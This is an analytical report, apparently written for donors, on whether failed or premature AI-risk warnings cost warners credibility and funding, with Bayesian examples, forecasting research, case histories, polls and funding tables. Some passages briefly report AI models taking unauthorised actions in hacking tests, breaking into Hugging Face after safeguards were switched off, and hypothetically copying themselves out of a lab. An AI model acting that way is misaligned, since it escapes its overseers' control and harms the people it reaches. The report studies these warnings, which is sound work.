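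A record like this is relevant to π, the belief a donor starts with. A donor who knows nothing about AI except that eminent people have often predicted disaster should start with a low π. The record matters less once she looks at the particular case, because Morgenthau's mistake about nuclear war is not evidence about whether anyone can control a machine cleverer than its makers. Mueller's own explanation weakens his case further. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint kept the peace, some of the dangers on his list were real, and the alarms may have encouraged the restraint.

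He makes a stronger point when he complains that today's alarmists are harder to prove wrong than Morgenthau was. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were "90 percent right". As the first table shows, a decade without extinction is only weak evidence against such a claim. If a warner issued ten unrelated warnings of 10 percent each and none came true, a donor who started with 50 percent confidence in the warner should drop to 26 percent. But AI warnings mostly concern the same event over overlapping years, so the evidence from uneventful decades does not add up in this way.

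No list of past extinction warnings could include one that came true. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, written about fears that physics experiments might destroy the Earth, points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Some philosophers and scientists infer that survival is poor evidence of safety. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is not biased in this way. If Thomas is right, the quiet-year formula holds for extinction as it does for anything else. Mueller's examples mostly avoid the problem, since even a third world war would probably have left survivors who could record that Morgenthau had been right.

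Even if Thomas is right, better reasoning cannot fix one problem with the warner's credibility. Over ten years, the donor who starts at 50 percent with λ at 0.1 faces a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, which would prove the warning sound and raise her belief to 100 percent, and a 68 percent chance of a quiet decade, which would lower it to 27 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two beliefs average 50 percent, as they should. But nobody would survive the catastrophe to raise their belief, so every audience still there to judge has moved towards scepticism, whether or not the warning was sound.

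Someone who correctly warns of extinction can gain credit only by predicting smaller events that happen first, such as a particular kind of accident or behaviour, and only if she said beforehand that those events would support her case.

### Safe doses and first alarms

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers people who dismiss a warning because earlier ones failed. He imagines a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 and at 500. By now the patient considers the doctor a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a California bill on testing the largest AI models, reasoned like the patient when they argued that earlier and smaller models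 had turned out to be safe.

His argument assumes that some dose is dangerous, that nobody knows which, and that the risk rises with the dose. It also assumes that the doctor said "this might hurt you" rather than "this will". Under these assumptions, a run of safe doses can make the doctor's theory less likely to be true while making the next dose riskier. Suppose there is an even chance that the drug is harmless, and otherwise the fatal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps. The chance that the first step kills is 5 percent. After nine safe steps, the chance that the drug is dangerous at all has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent, but the chance that the next step kills has risen to 9 percent. A donor can likewise lose faith in a warner and still have more reason than before to pay for precautions.

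Sceptics about AI should challenge the first premise. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is hard to dispute, but it concerns serious harm. Many people who accept it deny that any level of capability leads to extinction, so they would say there may be no fatal dose in that sense.

Alexander limits the argument with an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. The risk does not have to rise from one election to the next, so Penny can't claim she was just early. How fast she should lose credibility depends on the probability she gives. If she says 2 percent, a listener who starts with even odds that she is right should still be at 48.5 percent after three normal elections. The same listener should fall to about 0.1 percent if she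 says 90 percent.

People often overlook the probability attached to a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers treat two such warnings as failed predictions when no wolf comes, ignore the third, and are eaten. If the boy's figure is right, two false alarms in a row should happen about 90 percent of the time. One reader objected that a boy who shouts whenever the chance passes 5 percent is like an oversensitive car alarm, and that the villagers' reaction is understandable. The villagers could have tested him by counting how many of his warnings were followed by a wolf. If he is accurate, the chance of sixty such warnings without a wolf is less than 5 percent. The same reader noted that many people give probabilities for AI, ranging from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent.

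The website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* named the "Lemoine effect" after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. According to the site, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, and too early, so everyone else correctly dismisses it. People then keep dismissing the concern even when the technology has improved enough to justify it, because they have learned to think of it as silly.

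The first step is plausible on statistical grounds alone, because if people differ in how much evidence it takes to alarm them, the first to speak will tend to be the one who needed least. But "all alarms" is too strong, and the last step needs evidence. The site gives examples but no measurements. South Carolinians evacuated in record numbers for Hurricane Floyd after several near misses, which suggests that a dismissal need not last when the next danger is visibly greater. AI gives fewer visible cues than a hurricane, so the effect could be stronger there. A donor can guard against it by writing down why she rejected an alarm. A reason like "The model is too weak to do this" expires as models improve, so she can check it again when the next one comes out.

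None of this shows that a later alarm is sound. The Lemoine effect explains why people might ignore a warner who is right, but a warner who is wrong can cite it too.

### Always early

The replies so far all help the warner, and that should make a donor uneasy. Anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have been early. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and then asked them how they explained their mistakes. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book, lists seven defences the experts used. These included saying that the forecast was right but the timing was off, that it had nearly come true, that an improbable shock had intervened, and that it had been the right mistake to make given the stakes. AI warners could use all of these defences.

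Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem required. He called experts who explain the world through one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. When their forecasts failed, foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs 19 percent. If a failure should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 80 percent to 50, the average fox would have stopped at about 62 and the average hedgehog at about 74. When forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs made 80 percent of the required change, so a hedgehog with a mixed record could grow steadily more confident.

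The hedgehogs' excuses were sometimes true. When Tetlock gave experts partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs' scores improved, but they caught up with the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous. The hedgehogs also tended not to make the same allowance for their rivals. If a safety organisation says its forecast was merely early, a donor can ask whether it accepts that a sceptic who expected AI progress to stall might be merely early too.

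Another useful sign is whether the predicted dates have moved earlier or later. People whose predictions repeatedly fail push their dates back, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that estimates for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus came forward from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. That is evidence about how fast AI is arriving, but not about whether it will be dangerous, which the warners also claim.

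A donor who backs people because their past alarms came true may end up backing reckless forecasters, who correctly call more than their share of extreme events. In the interest-rate and inflation forecasts behind *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the analyst who correctly called six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others (Denrell 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

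Those analysts made new forecasts every quarter, and anyone could score them. A person who warned early about a pandemic and now warns about AI may have made only a few such predictions, too few to show whether she is reckless. Denrell's point is also a defence of honest sceptics. He suggests that people who thought the Beatles would fail were probably being sensible given what they knew.

Expertise is sometimes a better guide than past successes. Tetlock and Karvetski's long-range study used forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at judging which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger because it made their field look important, but the specialists exaggerated it less than the others did. Specialists in border disputes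 had no such advantage. The study offers at best modest support for trusting AI specialists, because only 15 forecasters counted as proliferation experts and a country's nuclear test is not much like the arrival of a new kind of machine.

### Agreeing the test beforehand

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps make "reputational bets". Before the event, each side states how likely some observable result is if its own theory is right, and how far it will change its mind if the result goes against it. A public scorecard then records which side changes its mind as promised and which tries to avoid doing so.

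A safety organisation could make such a bet with its critics. Suppose it gives a 70 percent chance that, within three years, independent evaluators will find that an AI system has copied itself out of a laboratory without instructions, and its critics give 10 percent. A donor who starts out undecided between them should become about 88 percent confident in the organisation's view if this happens, and 25 percent confident if it does not. In the second case the organisation can still argue that it was early, but it will have agreed in advance how much credibility it should lose.

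Much depends on which early indicators a supporter watches. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using a cluster of them, each closely linked to the eventual danger but only loosely to the others, so that no single fluke decides the matter. For questions that will take decades to settle, they suggest "reciprocal scoring", in which organisers divide skilled forecasters at random into teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. The teams get feedback within days, but they learn only how good forecasters think. If good forecasters share a blind spot about AI, the method will reward it.

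So far, people's forecasting accuracy has had little to do with how much existential risk they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two using the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, that had been resolved by then, and the correlations were close to zero. A donor therefore cannot choose between a warner and a sceptic by seeing who better forecasts next year's AI benchmarks. She needs predictions about the particular steps by which the warner expects the harm to happen.

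## What have earlier AI warnings cost those who gave them?

Anyone who wants to dismiss a new AI warning can point to several old ones, which people usually remember as more definite than they were. In the five cases below, nobody said that AI was certain to cause a catastrophe by a particular date, and only Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a probability. People ridiculed most of these warnings, but it is hard to find a lasting loss that any of them clearly caused.

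### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. The company published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment. It gave no probability or date for these harms and made no claim about extinction.

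Newspapers turned this into a story about a machine "too dangerous to release". Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that they could not check its results without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy.

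Opponents of AI regulation still cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm. They have a point about the model, though OpenAI had warned of misuse, not disaster. The warning did OpenAI no visible harm and evidently didn't deter Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Nobody has shown that the warning helped attract the investment.

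Holding a model back has since become respectable. When journalists asked about the September 2026 warnings, British government officials pointed to Anthropic's decision to restrict a less protected version of its Mythos 5.1 model to a few American organisations, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter contained no date or probability for a disaster. The nearest it came to a prediction was a list of questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

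No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company four months later, which made it easy to accuse him of wanting time to catch up. Researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as the linguist Emily Bender, objected that the letter distracted from that harm. In 2026, Amodei still thought the proposal had come too early.

Although the letter failed to persuade the laboratories, 69 percent of Americans in a large YouGov poll in April 2023 supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

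The idea later won support inside the industry too. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. The companies acted only after these accidents, and their restraint was limited, since on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

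### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories. The statement had no date or probability, so it was more a view about priorities than a forecast.

At first, the people who gave such warnings gained access to governments. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. After six years of asking, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. It linked the rise to headlines about extinction, though ChatGPT had also made AI much more familiar that year.

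The political mood had changed by February 2025, when the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

This was probably the largest loss of political standing in the five cases, but the statement may have had little to do with it. American voters had elected a president who had promised to repeal his predecessor's AI rules, and governments were competing for investment. An organisation that had never mentioned extinction would have faced the same officials. Still, some officials did use the lack of a catastrophe as an argument, as Sacks did later that year when he declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong".

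People who had warned about AI also lost a fight over legislation in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill on testing large models. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, and the state legislature had passed it. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He did not accuse its supporters of raising false alarms.

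### A scenario with a year in its title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and surpasses people at nearly everything within about another year. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and another in which developers slow down and humanity survives.

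*AI 2027* gave no probability for either of its endings, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The scenario used 2027 as a plausible year rather than a median estimate. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate for human-level AI was 2028, and most of his co-authors expected it later.

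In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The *Guardian* reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A reader of the headline could easily have concluded that he had earlier predicted a date for humanity's destruction.

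The project also compared its scenario with events in 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that speed, the programming milestone would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. In spring 2026, after stronger results from AI coding tools, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their estimates earlier again, by about a year and a half.

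The project published its reasons for the first revision and then moved its dates in the other direction when the evidence changed, so the revision was probably not the forced retreat that critics took it for. The project's real mistake was choosing a title that gave everyone a deadline its own authors did not quite believe in.

There is little sign that they lost access because of the scenario. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Many people had judged it a failure before 2027 began.

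### Two posts from Anthropic staff

In his resignation post of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting their belief, and he gave a date but no probability. Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning a way to make a system far more capable than any human reliably do what its makers intend.

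Hubinger also said that today's models carry little risk. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report, he was worried about a future superintelligence that emerges when AI repeatedly improves itself. Headlines omitted this qualification. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, mentioned it only in the text, and the headline also changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent.

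Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the answers in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control. But the survey questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's claim was considerably stronger than the typical researcher's.

Coxon's losses were mostly voluntary, because he resigned before his Anthropic shares vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had worked there for only four months and still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. Strangers also attacked his character. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was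 a Democratic operative.

Anthropic drew some of the criticism. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasted the company's warnings with its conduct, including its decision in February to drop a commitment to pause unilaterally. SiliconANGLE quoted the investor Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk of extinction should appear in the prospectus for its share sale.

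In return, Coxon's warning drew wide attention. Axios counted more than 115 million views of the post within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with two similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

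A strong false-alarm effect should have made Coxon's audience smaller than Leike's. But people can pay attention to a warning without believing it, and Lichtenberg thinks Coxon was lucky in his timing. Americans had become angry about data centres, the huge buildings that house AI computers. In two surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. The proportion who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at about 40 percent, so anger about data centres had grown without any general loss of faith in AI.

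Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's reach does not show that he was more credible than Leike or Sharma. The attention could also disappear as quickly as it came.

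### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Critics of the September warnings also alleged self-interest, a more damaging charge than bad timing. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accused the industry of "criti-hype", or exaggerating a technology's dangers to advertise its power. On this view, a company that says its product might end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and Jones wrote that he could no longer tell whether a new catastrophe was real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". He also suspected that companies wanted regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs.

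Marcus and the science writer Philip Ball made a milder version of the charge, accepting that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because every new warning leads investors to "toss in billions more". Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks that talk of extinction can obscure fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, whether or not anyone intends it.

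Marcus's charge fits some warners badly if it is about their motives. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, and the Future of Life Institute has no AI to sell. The charge is harder to dismiss if it is about the effects of warnings, because OpenAI attracted both attention and money while it was withholding GPT-2. But investors can also see how many customers a company has and what its models can do. Marcus doesn't show that money comes in faster after a warning than after an impressive product, which his claim would need.

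Ball also complains that journalists failed to question the people giving the warnings. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which Ball describes as "plucked out of thin air". Ball is right that the public can't check a number with no reasoning behind it. The lack of past cases is no objection in itself, though, because forecasters give probabilities for events that have never happened.

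He also objects to how people describe the break-in. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that, besides switching off safeguards, OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention. Saying that the model "went rogue" shifts the blame from a careless company to its software. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has taught the public to treat its staff as the only people qualified to judge the danger. If so, independent safety organisations have a particular reason to worry, because people who come to see extinction as the industry's story may stop listening to anyone who warns of it.

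Marcus's strongest argument is that he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine with hostile aims, if one existed, would kill every human being. Because this objection isn't about timing or marketing, a safety organisation would have to improve its argument to win him over, and couldn't do so just by surviving until events prove it right.

None of the three thinks AI is safe. Ball wants urgent legislation. Jones accepts that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, but complains that exaggeration has made those dangers harder to believe.

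### The search for a failed prediction

Defenders of the warnings reply that most of the alleged false alarms never happened. In early 2025 one defender examined a series of accusations that AI safety advocates had cried wolf, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had since proved false. Several critics had treated a call for regulation as a forecast of disaster, and others had misremembered what people said. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, estimated in 2023 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't be proved wrong until 2043.

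The same writer asked Twitter users for counterexamples and received none that was both specific and disproved. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic. It did turn up some real mistakes. One organisation had proposed strict controls, including a possible halt to development, for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations. Meta had already released a model above that level to the public, without any disaster.

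The pause letter and the extinction statement, though, have no failed predictions partly because they made none, so the lack of failures is little evidence of their writers' judgement. The defender seems to have recognised this, and has offered a deadline, accepting that it will be fair to say the safety movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years at most.

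### What has come true so far

| Warning | What its authors feared | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Little sign of it from GPT-2; criminals do use later models |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A race to build systems that nobody can control | Models have acted against instructions, but people could still stop them |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Human extinction | Unresolved |
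| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI overtakes the best programmers in early 2027 | Not yet due; progress in 2025 was slower than in the story |
| Coxon and Hubinger, 2026 | Possible extinction by 2030, or within ten years | Unresolved |

Warnings about criminals using AI have the best record. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received reports of 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate, and many of the attacks probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that such attacks were targeting critical infrastructure around the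 world, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Jones had written in early October that none of the industry's earlier alarms had come true. By December that was no longer fair to say of the warnings about misuse. But the British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of old ones, and that good security would prevent nearly all of them.

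The attacks are much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction. People directed them, and many sceptics about extinction had also expected criminals to use AI, so the attacks shouldn't change a donor's mind about which side is right. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, because the models did something nobody had asked them to do. How much better depends on whether one accepts Mitchell's explanation that the break-in was mainly a failure of security.

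### What the polls can show

No pollster seems to have asked the same people, year after year, how much they trust a particular organisation's warnings about AI. Our World in Data notes that even general opinion data on AI is rarely comparable over long periods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and could have tracked their trust over time, but it didn't ask about those who issue warnings.

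The closest substitute is polling on the danger itself. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent that November (YouGov 2023), 36 percent by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), and 37 percent in March 2025 before rising to 43 percent that June (both YouGov).

The ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error. It could be a false-alarm effect, since a year and a half had passed without a catastrophe. It could equally be that concern faded because the subject had left the headlines, much as people grew more reluctant to evacuate in the years after the 2005 hurricanes. Most of the lost concern had returned by the following summer, before the break-in at Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation.

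The recovery has been uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent for liberals but was 44 percent for conservatives. Later that month, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). After three years of warnings, conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, which a safety organisation could miss if it looked only at the national average.

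Other polls from September 2026 suggest that most Americans take the warnings seriously. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. A sizeable minority therefore accepts the criti-hype charge, though nobody knows whether it used to be smaller.

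Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as several of those leaders had warned. People who distrust a company may still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous. They may also have formed their fears without listening to the companies.

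Voters can evidently believe someone who warns about AI even when the warner has very little influence on how they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about three months before Coxon's post. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who expected extinction, only about one in fourteen named it.

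### A backlash foretold

In 2023, soon after the extinction statement, a researcher who shared its concerns wrote on an online forum that the campaign might have succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He predicted that by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some of its lesser harms but no catastrophe, and that the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Leaders who had risked their reputations on it would then be harder to persuade, just as the danger became acute. He advised his colleagues to say openly that they didn't know when the danger would arrive, and not to celebrate, because they might lose the argument again within five years.

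Some readers disagreed because they expected AI to keep improving so visibly that nobody would dismiss the earlier warnings, even if catastrophe were decades away. One reader replied that steady improvement might have the opposite effect, because people who enjoyed a useful and apparently harmless technology would conclude that the "doomers" had merely delayed it.

He and his critics were both partly right. Officials were mocking the warnings by 2025, three years earlier than he predicted. Then stronger models and real incidents revived the concern, as his critics had expected. His main prediction remains untested because it applies only if 2028 arrives without a catastrophe.

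Meanwhile, more leaders have risked their reputations. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

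So far these are proposals that bind no government. They also followed months of cyberattacks and accidents, so the people who gave the warnings can't claim all the credit. But they are very different from Vance's speech in Paris less than two years earlier. The forum post also advised planning for the day when the warning embarrasses the politicians who repeated it. If AI has done nothing worse than help criminals by 2028, Burnham's opponents will be able to quote his words against him.

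## Does the money leave AI safety organisations?

The largest donor to AI safety more than doubled its giving in 2025, the same year that American officials mocked people who had warned about AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and bringing new people into the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

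There has been no general withdrawal of funding from AI safety organisations, although some did lose theirs. Several of the main donors have grown richer during the boom because they own shares in AI companies, and nobody yet knows how a slump would affect their giving.

### A few large donors

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grant-makers last updated on 1 November, gives the figures below, in millions of dollars. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

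| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts everything in two of Coefficient's funds. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and is expected to supply about 54 percent in 2026. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is 62 percent. The foundation said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by November.

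Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to depend on Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Its giving nearly doubled in 2026, when Moskovitz joined as a second donor. He gave $29 million of the main round and Tallinn gave the other $34 million, which was about as much as the fund gave in all of 2025.

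AI companies pay for their own safety teams, which these totals leave out, but they have given outsiders much less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

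### Did donors leave when the warnings looked wrong?

If donors behaved like the backers in Shleifer and Vishny's model, giving should have fallen in 2025. The table lists events alongside annual giving, in millions of dollars, by the two funders with the clearest yearly records.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | How the warnings were faring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 41 | Public concern about extinction fell; California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
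| 2025 | 351 | 35 | Vance dismissed worries about safety; GPT-5 disappointed users |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | 64 | AI models broke into Hugging Face; Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings |

Tallinn's fund gave 15 percent less in 2025, but the $6 million drop was small compared with Coefficient's $183 million increase. Longview also more than doubled its giving that year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, fell from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million, and closed in 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed administrative friction over certain kinds of grant, and several of them planned to keep making grants elsewhere.

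Coefficient says it sped up because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. The head of its AI grant-making cites better coding agents, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI, and writes that people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct". Coefficient therefore responds mainly to progress in AI rather than to whether a disaster has happened. The fund in Shleifer and Vishny's model likewise attracts money when an asset's price moves part of the way towards its true value. By the same reasoning, Coefficient would have grounds to slow down if AI progress stalled for several years.

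Coefficient's other reason for giving more is that it expects many new donors and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the money well. That reason doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sound. Coefficient also says that its work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff, not money. A jump in its giving may therefore reflect only new hires or the simpler approval process it has also introduced.

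Yearly totals can also hide a temporary drop in giving. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A few commitments of that size can offset months of hesitation, so donors could have held back for the whole autumn after GPT-5's release without the annual figure showing it.

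The totals are an even poorer measure of funding for warnings, because most of the money pays for research. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, estimated in 2025 that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to direct political advocacy, though he thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. At 3 percent, advocates would have received about $17 million of the 2025 total. If donors had halved that amount, the total would have fallen by only 1.5 percent.

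### The grants that vanished with FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 also brought down the Future Fund, a major AI safety funder. The fund had opened that February, and its main funder was FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by September. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, about $32 million of the first $132 million was for AI safety.

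When FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's entire team resigned, saying they did not expect it to honour the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy estate also recovered about $70 million already given to more than 50 nonprofits, not all of which worked on AI.

Doubts about AI risk played no part in this loss of funding. The grant-makers still believed in the cause, but they no longer had the money to support it. The collapse also interrupted a grant to ProPublica, a newsroom that had never warned of an AI catastrophe.

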